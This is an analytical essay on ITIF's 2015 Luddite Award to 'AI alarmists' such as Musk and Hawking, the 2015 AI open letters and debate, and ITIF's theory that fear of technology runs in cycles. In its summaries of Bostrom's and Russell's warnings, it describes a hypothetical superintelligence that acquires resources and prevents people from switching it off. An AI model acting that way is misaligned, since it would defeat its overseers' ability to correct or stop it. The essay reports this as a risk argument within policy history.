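# ITIF's tech-panic theory and its 2015 Luddite Award for warnings about AI

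## ITIF, the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015, and the Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C., that argues for faster innovation. It holds that public fear of a new technology follows a cycle, rising well above the evidence of harm and then subsiding as people get used to the technology. It calls such a wave of fear a "tech panic". In January 2016, ITIF applied this view to people who were warning about artificial intelligence (AI). It gave its 2015 Luddite Award, a mock prize for enemies of technological progress, to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and named two people, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The award is named after the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the early 19th century.

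Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF and was its president when it made the award. He was still president nearly eight years later, when he told a US Senate forum that AI would change the labour market gradually and that the change would be manageable with some help from Congress (Atkinson, 2023). Daniel Castro, an ITIF vice president, also ran the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's data and AI policy institute.

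A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. None existed in 2015, and the dispute was over whether anyone should worry about it yet. Those who warned about superintelligence thought it might be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Their warning differed from complaints about privacy or jobs because a society can look at the damage in those cases and try again.

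The precautionary principle is the rule that governments may restrict a technology before anyone has proven it harmful. It appeals most where a mistake would be irreversible. ITIF objects to such caution because it thinks a society that will not take risks will stagnate. In its summary of the 2015 nominees, ITIF (2015) wrote that "neo-Luddites", its label for opponents of technological progress, want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

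### The warnings, and who signed what

The fullest argument came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom reasons that a machine able to improve its own design might pass human ability quickly, and that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, even without malice. Its designers would therefore have to get the goal right beforehand, and nobody knows how to write human values down in a form that a machine can follow. ITIF's full report on the nominees, which Price (2015) quoted at length in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* for *The Guardian*, left this reasoning out of its description of the book and said that the machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us".

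Musk's remarks gave ITIF some basis for its complaint about "sci-fi doomsday scenarios". At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon" and that he was coming round to some regulatory oversight. He also said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, a remark that the World Science Festival later replayed to open a discussion of machine morality. (Silicon UK, a technology news site, misdates the symposium to 2015.) FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he had already told the television channel CNBC of a "potentially dangerous outcome", and Price says he discussed the *Terminator* films on the same channel.

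In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." *Waiting for Skynet*, an essay from CSIS, another Washington think tank, quotes this sentence without naming him. According to IBTimes UK, his reason was that such a machine would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", while humans rely on slow biological evolution. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered readers' questions on Reddit in January 2015 (Silicon UK describes this as a BBC interview). He said he was among those concerned about superintelligence, agreed with Musk, and expected the problem to be some decades away.

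There were also two open letters from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letters asked for quite different things, but much of the press coverage of the award mixed them up.

Galef (2015) announced the January letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It calls the potential benefits of AI "huge" and asks for research on how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention demons or extinction, or ask for restrictions. An accompanying paper of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave examples of such research. The letter eventually collected 11,251 signatures. By August 2015, Musk had donated $10 million to the institute to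 pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

Gizmodo Australia reported that Gates signed the letter alongside Hawking and Musk, but the evidence is against it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, announced the letter on the day it came out, when a little over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. CSER is unlikely to have named Horvitz but left out Gates, a founder of Microsoft, if Gates had signed by then. He could have been among the thousands who signed later, but Gizmodo Australia offered no evidence of this. Most likely, his separate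 remarks were confused with the letter.

The July letter, presented on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, did call for a prohibition. It asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) put the first signatories at over 1,000 researchers, including Hawking, Musk and Russell. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 worked in AI or robotics. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed; Gates is not among the signatories named in the press. The signatories were worried about an arms race between armies, not about superintelligence. The precautionary principle fits this letter well enough but fits the January letter badly,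 since a request for research restricts nobody.

### The debate at ITIF in June 2015

Between the two letters, Atkinson argued the matter in person with some of the people concerned at a public debate on 30 June 2015. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF named Musk and Gates and asked whether the sky was really falling. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, their answer to the nominations, wrote that Atkinson chaired the panel. This seems to be a mistake, since according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Castro opened the event and Atkinson was one of the speakers. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, also lists him as a panelist.

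The other speakers were Russell; Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable machines safe; and two roboticists, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) reports an exchange between Atkinson and Russell. Atkinson suggested that the danger was limited because nobody could yet design a robot with intentions. Russell replied that a machine is dangerous even without intentions if it takes in more information than a person, looks further ahead, and has somewhat different goals. He added that people could not count on switching off a superintelligent system, because it would have anticipated that. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for.

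According to ITIF's own account, Atkinson agreed that work on AI safety should start now. InsideSources, a news service, reported that he supported funding for it and wanted AI research as a whole to double or triple. But he objected to how researchers talked about the risk in public. He thought policymakers and journalists would seize on talk of an apocalypse and government funding would suffer. He preferred that researchers say something like "we are a community of responsible scientists who are building safety into this thing" and add that they were pretty sure it would work.

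This advice suits only a researcher who is in fact pretty sure. Russell said at the same event that there was "not nearly enough work on making sure it isn't a threat". Soares said that if researchers believed there was even a one-in-twenty chance that AI would end humanity, that would be "a huge frickin' deal". People who hold such views cannot give the reassurance Atkinson wanted without misleading the public, and he did not explain how they should describe a small chance of a very large disaster.

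FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that he also accused some of the panelists of advocating Luddism, the word that would cause the fuss in December. None of them had opposed AI research. Soares said outright that the call to action was not to stop doing AI, and Veloso disliked the idea of any limits on innovation, remarking that even a hair dryer carries some risk. Arkin came closest to the position ITIF feared. He called his own profession "an arrogant crew" that needed outside help and suggested that applicants for federal research grants should explain the social implications of their work, though he added that this shouldn't limit anyone.

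### The nominees

ITIF (2015) had launched the Luddite Award half a year earlier, on 5 January 2015, with a report by Atkinson and a public vote on the ten people or organisations that had done most in 2014 "to smash the engines of innovation". The candidates included the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and the French government, for stopping Amazon from shipping books free of charge. One entry, "The Media and Pundits Claiming That 'Robots' Are Killing Jobs", was already about automation. ITIF (2015) later reported that the winners were the states that had blocked the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to customers, listed in the nomination as Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas. Tesla is Musk's company, and he headed the group that won the next award.

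On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten new nominees, in no particular order of merit:

1. Alarmists, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", touting an AI apocalypse.
2. Advocates of a ban on "killer robots", with Hawking and Chomsky as the examples.
3. Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers.
4. Europe, China and others, for siding with taxi drivers against car-sharing passengers.
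5. The US paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling.
6. California's governor, for vetoing radio-frequency tags in driver's licences.
7. Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science", meaning research by volunteers.
8. The Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation.
9. The Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food ("genetically improved", in ITIF's wording).
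10. Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras.

The first entry lists the AI alarmists for what they said, while every other entry concerns a law, a veto, a regulation or a campaign against a particular product or practice. Price quotes ITIF's own definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That fits a governor with a veto better than it fits Musk, who ten days earlier had helped to announce OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. His remark about regulatory oversight is the best evidence for ITIF's side, but ITIF did not rely on it in its announcements and objected instead to his remark about summoning a demon.

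Gates's place on the list is less clear than the headlines suggested. The nominee announcement does not mention him, and the first entry, which VentureBeat quoted word for word that month, names only Musk and Hawking. Yet The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) prints the same entry with Gates added, and IBTimes UK reported that ITIF had labelled all three men alarmists. Russell and Tegmark also complained that ITIF had called out Gates by name. The simplest explanation is that the full report named Gates but the press release did not.

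Atkinson made a separate argument against the campaigners who opposed autonomous weapons. In passages quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he argued that replacing soldiers with robots would make an army more capable and put fewer of its people at risk. He thought such weapons could be programmed to engage only known enemy combatants, which might even reduce civilian casualties. Gizmodo Australia agreed that robots could save soldiers' lives, but doubted that they could tell combatants from civilians and pointed out that the enemy would eventually have them too. The signatories raised a similar objection to this last one, and Atkinson does not answer it by estimating what one army would gain.

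### The reasons ITIF gave

ITIF's complaint about the AI warnings rested on two checkable claims about the future. The first concerned timing. ITIF wrote in the report that whether machines would ever become fully autonomous was debatable, but that it "should not be debatable" that this was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". This wording is strange, because ITIF's own panel had debated the question in June. ITIF's write-up of the event gave estimates of 5 to 150 years for superhuman machine intelligence, a range that IDG News Service attributes to Soares alone. That range includes both a decade and a century. ITIF also cited as evidence the technology of the day, such as IBM's Watson and the Nest thermostat, which clearly did not threaten humanity. But Bostrom and Hawking were talking about machines that did not exist yet, so the harmlessness of existing ones is weak evidence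 against their warnings.

Atkinson's second claim was that doomsday talk would make it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support AI research, and that a continued "negative campaign" could dry up funding. In a passage that the Kurzweil Library quotes, he asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He evidently expected funding to continue for work on how "to control, rather than enable AI". In the announcement of the result, he added that fear among policymakers and the public would erode support for research, development and adoption, and that the country would lose productivity, jobs and wages as a result. Each of these steps is plausible, but Atkinson gave no example there of a budget that had shrunk for this reason, and Gizmodo Australia thought the billions then going into AI showed that his worry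 was overstated.

### The vote and the result

ITIF chose the winner through an online poll open to anyone. On 19 January 2016, after a month of voting, it announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent. It did not say how many people had voted, and no figure seems to have been published since. The winning share was well above the 10 percent that an even split among the ten candidates would have given each, but 73 percent of voters chose someone else. The result supports no further conclusion, because the voters were whoever came across the poll, and ITIF had drawn up the shortlist and worded the entries, so nobody could vote for the view that the warnings were reasonable.

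ITIF's announcement gave the prize to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who it said had stirred "fear and hysteria" in 2015. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not", Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking, whom he called pioneers of science and technology. But he argued that they had demonised AI in the popular imagination and so given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. He conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including research on safety, and called this ironic.

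ITIF's position was narrower than its award suggested. It accused Musk and others of speaking carelessly in public and thereby harming funding. It did not claim that AI was free of risk or that safety research was a waste, and it did not accuse Musk of wanting to stop AI. The complaint was reasonable, and even Soares partly shared it, saying in June that he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator. But ITIF had introduced its nominees as the year's most egregious cases of neo-Luddism, and it gave Musk the award, then explained that he was not a Luddite. This was an awkward way to argue for careful language.

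### How the press told it

Most newspapers reported the people ITIF had named as the winners and left out the coalition they were part of. City AM's headline was *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*, and IBTimes UK wrote that the two had "jointly won". In April 2016, WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* named Musk as the winner, with Hawking in brackets. In *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, for the news site *Inverse*, Patel wrote that the "grand prize" went to Musk, Wozniak and Hawking, then conceded that "technically" it had gone to alarmists in general. ITIF had not mentioned Wozniak in either announcement. Patel included him because Patel thought the award was about the July letter, which Wozniak had signed.

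Blum, also in *Inverse*, had already made the same mistake, explaining the "alarmists" entry as a response to the July letter, although the campaign against killer robots had its own entry. Bolton (2016) repeated the mistake in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, published in *The Independent*, and wrongly added that the letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. He also wrote that ITIF had not directly named Musk and Hawking among the nominees, but both names are in the first line of the list. These errors led readers to confuse a dispute about speculative long-term risk with one about a weapons treaty.

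Still, ITIF contributed to the shorthand. It put the two famous names in the nominee announcement and in Atkinson's first quotation about the result, and on its website ITIF (2015) listed an *International Business Times* story under a headline naming Gates, Musk and Hawking. Without the names there would have been little to report. The timing also helped, by chance. The nominations came out on 21 December, the same day Musk's company SpaceX launched and landed a rocket, and The Conversation's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015) opened its reply with that coincidence.

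*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a March 2016 blog post from ACM Ubiquity, a computing society's magazine, is one of the few accurate summaries, although it calls the whole exercise dumb. It quotes the "loose coalition" wording in full and names Musk and Hawking as members. The post covers the awards for 2014 and 2015. ITIF had described the prize as annual, but no later edition has been found, and the AI alarmists appear to have been its last winners.

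## ITIF's theory that fear of new technology runs in a cycle

ITIF set out its view of public fear in *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, published on 10 September 2015, three months before it nominated AI alarmists for its Luddite Award. That report, by Castro and his colleague Alan McQuinn, dealt only with fears about privacy. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, extended the account to technology in general and called it the tech panic cycle. Their report came out in May 2023, when the newest object of fear was generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or music on request.

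Castro and McQuinn began with what the research firm Gartner calls the hype cycle, in which companies announce new products as "revolutionary" and expectations rise sharply, then fall. In their view, many people have learned to discount hype but not the fear that comes with it. An advocate exaggerates a risk, journalists repeat the claim to politicians and the public, and a frenzy follows. Then people try the product, find it useful and forget the frenzy, so they are just as susceptible to the next one. Castro and McQuinn thought this did damage by putting off both customers and governments. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, because of privacy concerns. Governments had delayed smart meters and electronic identification partly because privacy advocates objected.

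### The four stages

ITIF draws the cycle as a curve of public fear over time, divides it into four stages and names the turning points between them.

During Trusting Beginnings, hardly anyone outside a circle of inventors, engineers and commentators knows about the technology, so hardly anyone worries about it. This stage ends at the Point of Panic, when advocates raise the alarm. In 2015 ITIF called these advocates "privacy fundamentalists", a term it took from the privacy researcher Alan Westin. Grady and Castro call them alarmists or doomsayers. They argue that the technology has been used too little at this stage for alarmists to point to actual misuse, so alarmists "target imaginary harms rather than real ones". They cite a claim by the campaign group Access Now that Microsoft had trained Vall-E, a system that generates speech, by secretly listening to people on its Teams software.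 Grady and Castro say Microsoft used a public collection of audio recordings. Because the public has no experience with the technology, it often believes such claims.

Fear then grows during the Rising Panic stage. Politicians repeat the claims in hearings, speeches and draft laws, which makes them respectable. Established companies that stand to lose business often lead the campaign against the technology. Journalists cover the story because it attracts readers, and once there is enough coverage, only the most outrageous claims still get attention. The stage ends when fear reaches its peak, called the Height of Hysteria.

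Fear declines again as people use the technology. In the Deflating Fears stage, they see what it is good for and notice that much of the predicted harm hasn't happened. Castro and McQuinn added that such harm often doesn't happen because attitudes adjust quickly and "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable", in a passage that Adam Thierer, a scholar of technology policy, quotes in his review of the report. Alarmists continue their warnings with less success. A scandal or a new feature may set off what Grady and Castro call a micropanic, but fear generally keeps declining. At the Point of Practicality, society has absorbed the technology and stops believing the warnings.

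The final stage is Moving On. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) defines it as the phase in which "the vast majority of consumers" no longer believe the advocates' claims. By then the alarmists have found something newer to worry about. Grady and Castro add that people at this stage ridicule the old fears, sometimes including those who first raised them. Their example is *Wired*, which printed the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and a more measured piece, "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer", in 2008. But their endnotes credit the first essay to Bill Joy and the second to Lucas Graves, so the example shows that the magazine changed its tone but not that Joy changed his mind.

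The theory is most convincing as an account of timing. Pollsters ask people about a technology, and legislators feel pressure to act on it, just when the public knows least about it. Castro (2015) applied this point to opinion polls in *The Sky is Not Falling*, his slides for the report's launch. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had cited a 2014 survey in which 87 percent of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect. Castro put the figure under the heading "Poll Numbers Should Not Drive Policymaking". If concern is routinely far higher in a technology's second year than in its tenth, a poll from the second year is a poor guide to the rules people will want later, even if some of the early concerns were sound.

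### Who drives a panic

Grady and Castro name four influences that they find in all tech panics: elitism, legacy industries, antitech crusaders and news media.

Grady and Castro use "elitism" to mean the resentment people with status feel when a new tool gives everyone else access to what was once theirs alone. Cheap 19th-century novels told working-class stories to working-class readers, and respectable critics said the books demoralised them. When the cinema offered entertainment to the same public, one minister compared it to "tons of filthy literature". Legacy industries are those whose income the technology threatens. Grady and Castro do not discuss them separately, but the histories they recount include examples, from the monks who copied books by hand to the musicians' unions that fought the gramophone record.

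Grady and Castro describe the antitech crusaders as professional critics who need a danger to sell books and raise money. Their examples include former technology executives who now criticize their old employers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Soares ran at the time of ITIF's 2015 debate. They point out that the institute received nearly $15 million from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. They also argue that dystopian stories sell newspapers and that journalists try to outdo each other. *The New York Times* printed "The Evils of Dime Novel Literature" in 1879 and "Censors Destroyed Evil Picture Films" in 1911.

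These motives are real, but they don't show that anyone has exaggerated. Companies that sell a technology usually have much more money at stake, and they have a motive to play down its risks. The 2015 report at least opened with their hype. The four drivers from 2023 all increase fear, so a reader who relied on them would only expect public concern to be too high.

### Recorded sound and the other historical cases

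Grady and Castro trace printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures through the whole cycle. Recorded sound is probably the most instructive example, because the people who feared it had an organisation and eventually went on strike against it.

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and machines went on general sale towards the end of the century. Their sound was poor and they posed little threat to live music, so this was the period of Trusting Beginnings. There were a few early complaints. In 1878 *The New York Times* asked who would dare to speak frankly at home with a phonograph around, and suggested using "a hemp rope" on Edison. Grady and Castro call the suggestion gruesome, though it reads more like a joke.

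Recording then improved until some artists could make a living from records alone, which brought on the Point of Panic. The American composer John Philip Sousa wrote an essay, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, which Grady and Castro date to 1908. He thought recorded music would cause singing to decline as an accomplishment, discourage study, and even spoil romance. Grady and Castro consider all this overblown, but they concede that he raised a legitimate question about whether a company violates a composer's property rights when its machines reproduce his work a thousandfold.

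Rising Panic followed in the 1920s and 1930s. *The Jazz Singer* brought sound into the cinema in 1927, and from about 1932 the jukebox could fill a bar or hotel with cheap music. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, unsuccessfully asked the Federal Radio Commission to limit the playing of records on air. James Petrillo, who led the union, complained that no other workman "create[s] the machine which destroys him". Jazz also set off a moral scare. Between 1922 and 1927, newspapers ran headlines blaming it for delinquency, suicide, murder and bodily ailments, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro think that racial fear of Black music contributed to the scare, and they are surely right. They place the Height of Hysteria at the point when the moral fears and the job fears combined, but they give no year.

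By 1942 the public had taken to records. A study of 796 US radio stations found that recordings filled 55.9 percent of the airtime given to music. That year the union forbade its members to make any more records. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, and after a Senate committee hearing the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties for its members. According to Grady and Castro, fears then deflated and the Moving On stage began. In the 1970s musicians again feared losing work, this time to disco and drum machines, but live music in the United States now earns far more than it did then.

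This account fits the curve well as a history of what listeners thought, but it is much weaker as a refutation of what musicians feared. The 55.9 percent shows that records were popular, but it also means that most of the music on American radio no longer needed a musician in the studio, which was the union's complaint. Grady and Castro call the fear of job losses "clearly unfounded" by then because recordings had not replaced live shows. They don't say how many players had lost work, and a comparison with revenues in the 1970s cannot show this. The dispute ended after the union stopped work and won a share of the money from records, a concession close to the one Sousa had wanted for composers. This looks more like bargaining over a real loss than a fear that faded with time.

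The other cases follow the same pattern. Newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and runaway boys in the late 19th century, but by the early 1950s *The Vancouver Sun* lamented that a third of British children could not read properly and blamed films, television and radio. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, held the cinema largely responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, again as Home Secretary, he told Parliament that it prevented more crime than it caused. The 2015 report also covered the portable camera, a case that Empoprise-BI (2015), a personal blog, quotes at length. A Connecticut newspaper warned "Beware the Kodak" in 1888, and President Theodore Roosevelt scolded a boy for trying to photograph him, but nearly everyone now carries a camera.

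Film fits the theory less neatly than Samuel's change of heart suggests. Grady and Castro write in their introduction that policymakers of the past were unlikely to do much to restrict such technologies. Yet in their chapter on film, they write that politicians "began heavily regulating" it at the Height of Hysteria. The British Board of Film Censors had two rules when it started in 1913 and seven by 1926, and the American production code required films to uphold "Christian values". Censors had already cleaned up films by the time the public calmed down, so this case can't show whether it would have calmed down anyway.

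The fear of cameras had some basis too, even though people eventually got used to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* recounts how Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey used a photograph of Elizabeth Peck in an advertisement without her consent. The company gave her another name and presented her as a nurse who had been drinking its whiskey for years, but she was not a nurse and did not drink.

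### How ITIF measured a panic

To show that people fear a technology more than the evidence justifies, a researcher has to measure both the fear and the harm. The 2015 report's most concrete attempt to measure fear was for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that identify an object to an electronic reader by radio. Castro's slides show the number of articles about RFID and privacy from 2000 to 2015, in two-year periods.

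Such a count can also fall because journalists lose interest in the technology itself. RFID Journal's *Searching for Meaning in Google's RFID Statistics* (2015) reported that Google searches for "RFID" had peaked in 2005 and fallen to about a fifth of that level by June 2015. The number of articles about RFID and privacy could have fallen as far without anyone becoming less afraid. The share of RFID articles that dealt with privacy would have been a better measure, since it allows for the general loss of interest.

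It is also uncertain whether the public lost its fear of RFID by living with it. In the early 2000s, the tags looked as though they might replace barcodes in shops. The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification* says that they often worked less well than the industry had hoped, and that a determined consumer group, Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering, opposed the industry. ITIF's explanation requires people to use the feared product and find it harmless, but shoppers had no chance to do so if the tags never spread to everyday groceries.

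ITIF also tried survey data. On 19 January 2016, the same day it announced the Luddite Award result, it published ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016). The Pew Research Center had asked Americans whether they would accept six different trades of personal information for some benefit. They were most willing to accept the oldest technologies, such as workplace cameras and supermarket loyalty cards, and least willing to accept newer ones, such as smart thermostats and devices that report a customer's driving to an insurer. ITIF then compared two of the answers with older surveys:

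| Technology | Earlier survey | Pew survey, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras at work to catch theft | 15% agreed, 43% disagreed (2005) | 54% acceptable, 24% not |
| Supermarket loyalty cards | 52% worried about how much information shops collected (2004) | 32% found the trade unacceptable |

ITIF warned twice that the surveys used different methods, but the camera figures are still impressive, since both questions concerned theft at work and opinion swung from clearly against to clearly in favour. The loyalty card figures are weak evidence, because a shopper can worry about how much a supermarket knows and still take the discount. The two questions could have drawn these answers even if asked in the same week. The ranking by age has a different weakness, because a device that monitors someone's driving may be more intrusive than a loyalty card, however long it has been around. Such a ranking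 also leaves out products that people rejected. Google Glass was off the market by the time ITIF cited it as a victim of privacy fears, so people could no longer get used to it.

To its credit, ITIF made a testable prediction. It expected that if Pew repeated the survey in a few years, concern about the newer technologies would have declined and even newer ones would be the most feared.

### Hype cycles, moral panics and technopanics

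Very little in the theory was new in 2015, as its more careful supporters acknowledged. ITIF took the shape of its curve from Gartner's hype cycle. As Henwood (2015) summarises that cycle in *Panic in Privacy City*, a technology starts noisily, climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, and then climbs a slope of enlightenment to a plateau of productivity. ITIF replaced expectations with fear and left out the second climb. Both curves end with the technology succeeding, so neither has an obvious place for one that turns out badly.

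The idea of an exaggerated public reaction came from sociology. In 1972 the British sociologist Stanley Cohen described a moral panic as an episode in which a condition or group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, the mass media stereotype it, and editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it. ITIF's sequence clearly derives from Cohen's, but his was looser, since it could stall or go off course and had two possible endings. Sometimes people forget the panic, which is the ending ITIF largely kept. At other times, Cohen wrote, it "has more serious and long-lasting repercussions", including changes in the law. He also cautioned that calling something a moral panic doesn't imply that the thing doesn't exist.

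In *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, Garland reports the five features that two later sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, use to identify a moral panic in their standard text: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad agreement, disproportion between the reaction and the threat, and volatility, meaning the panic arises suddenly and can vanish as quickly. Garland thinks the list omits the moral element, which Cohen considered essential. Disproportion is the important feature for ITIF's purposes. An observer can see that fear is widespread and rising without knowing anything about the technology, but calling the fear disproportionate requires an independent estimate of the danger, which the curve doesn't provide.

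The nearest source for ITIF's theory is *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013). Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He defined technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, especially when the young use them. He borrowed the term "threat inflation" from foreign policy research, where it means elites' attempts to arouse more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. His explanations for pessimism about technology include most of ITIF's four drivers, among them elitist intellectuals, special interests and a press that profits from bad news. The paper also has a section on "fear cycles".

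Two years before that, in Technology Liberation Front's *Techno-Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), Thierer had counted a new panic roughly every three to five years since the 1980s, over things such as music lyrics, video games and internet pornography. He admitted that it was "impossible to be scientific about this" and that there was no way to compare the panics' severity. He was also unsure why they end. He would have liked to credit education, but he was convinced there might be a more cynical explanation, that new panics crowd out old ones. Perhaps people can only take so much fear at once, or journalists exhaust one story and need another.

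The reason fear fades matters a good deal for ITIF. If people use a technology and find it harmless, the fading is some evidence that the warnings were wrong, but it is no evidence about the technology if newspapers have just moved on. Grady and Castro say both that familiarity deflates fear and that "new panics crowd out the old", but they don't try to work out how much each contributes.

### Thierer's review and other objections

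ITIF invited Thierer to comment at the launch of the 2015 report, and he reviewed it the next day in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015). He called it an important contribution and agreed with nearly all of it. His main criticism was that Castro and McQuinn avoided saying what privacy harm would be serious enough to justify a panic. "Certainly there must be something", he wrote. He blamed this on the difficulty of defining privacy and admitted that he had the same failing.

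The objection is polite but serious. If nobody says beforehand what a justified alarm would look like, every alarm resembles a panic while it is going on, and the theory gives no way to tell exaggerated alarms from justified ones. ITIF's account of the launch, *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), records that Thierer asked for a better way to decide when to press the button. The only guidance it offers is Castro's advice that governments should intervene when there is clear harm and that privacy groups should focus on "realized rather than anticipated harms". This is close to the innovation principle, which ITIF prefers to the precautionary principle. The innovation principle is to assume that a technology is good and deal with its harms if they arise. That works tolerably for harms that a society can repair afterwards.

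Thierer also had smaller complaints. Castro and McQuinn had written that privacy professionals have "a vested interest in inflating the perceived privacy risk" of new technology, and had singled out the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Thierer knew many of its members and said that most of them spent their time calming such panics. He thought the report blamed many advocacy groups equally when a small core raised most of the alarm. He also wished it had discussed remedies, such as consumer education or lawsuits after the fact. Stewart Baker, a lawyer, was harsher about the campaigners. The IAPP reported that he told privacy professionals that moral panics had become "a business model" for privacy groups, although he also advised the professionals to respect the people campaigning against them.

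Others at the launch worried about governments violating privacy. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association, argued that market forces discipline private companies that abuse personal data, but not governments. Morgan Reed of the App Association feared that governments might use the report to justify their own privacy violations. ITIF reported that all the panelists agreed that government uses need more care. This is in tension with the report's complaint that privacy advocates had held up electronic identification and other public projects.

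The best outside objection came from Tim Henwood, writing for the office of New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. He argued that Castro and McQuinn ignore what the warnings achieve. Each scare helps later products protect privacy better, because designers learn where the danger lies and customers and lawmakers decide what they will tolerate. In his view, the people who raised the alarm are partly responsible for the calm at the end of the curve, yet Castro and McQuinn count that calm against them. He mentioned the researchers who had hacked a Jeep after years of unheeded warnings. *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a short post on the Canadian legal blog Slaw, made a similar argument and recommended building privacy into a product from the start.

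Castro had some sympathy for this. At the report's launch, he said it did not set out to vilify privacy fundamentalists, who "serve an important role in identifying consumer harm". *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States*, from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, omits that qualification. It describes the same cycle, with RFID tags, cameras and loyalty cards as its examples, and then continues under the heading "Privacy Fundamentalism Is a Moral Panic".

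### The advice to wait for the final stage

Castro and McQuinn had asked whether people exaggerate threats to privacy. By 2023, Grady and Castro had extended the same four stages to fears about jobs, morals, misinformation and the end of humanity. They judged that generative AI was in the Rising Panic stage and had not yet reached the Height of Hysteria. Their evidence included newspaper headlines, an open letter with more than 25,000 signatures asking for a pause in AI development, and some factual claims about what chatbots could not do.

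ITIF expected the usual objection that AI is unlike anything before it, and answered it under the heading "This Time Is Not Different". It argues that people always say this about new technologies, often because they have forgotten what earlier generations said. Its example is Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, who claimed in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. In fact, newspapers of the 1800s and early 1900s accused bicycles of driving people insane. The example shows that Harris was wrong about bicycles, and it gives readers reason to doubt claims that past technologies arrived without protest. Whether past cases can also support a forecast about a new technology is a harder question.

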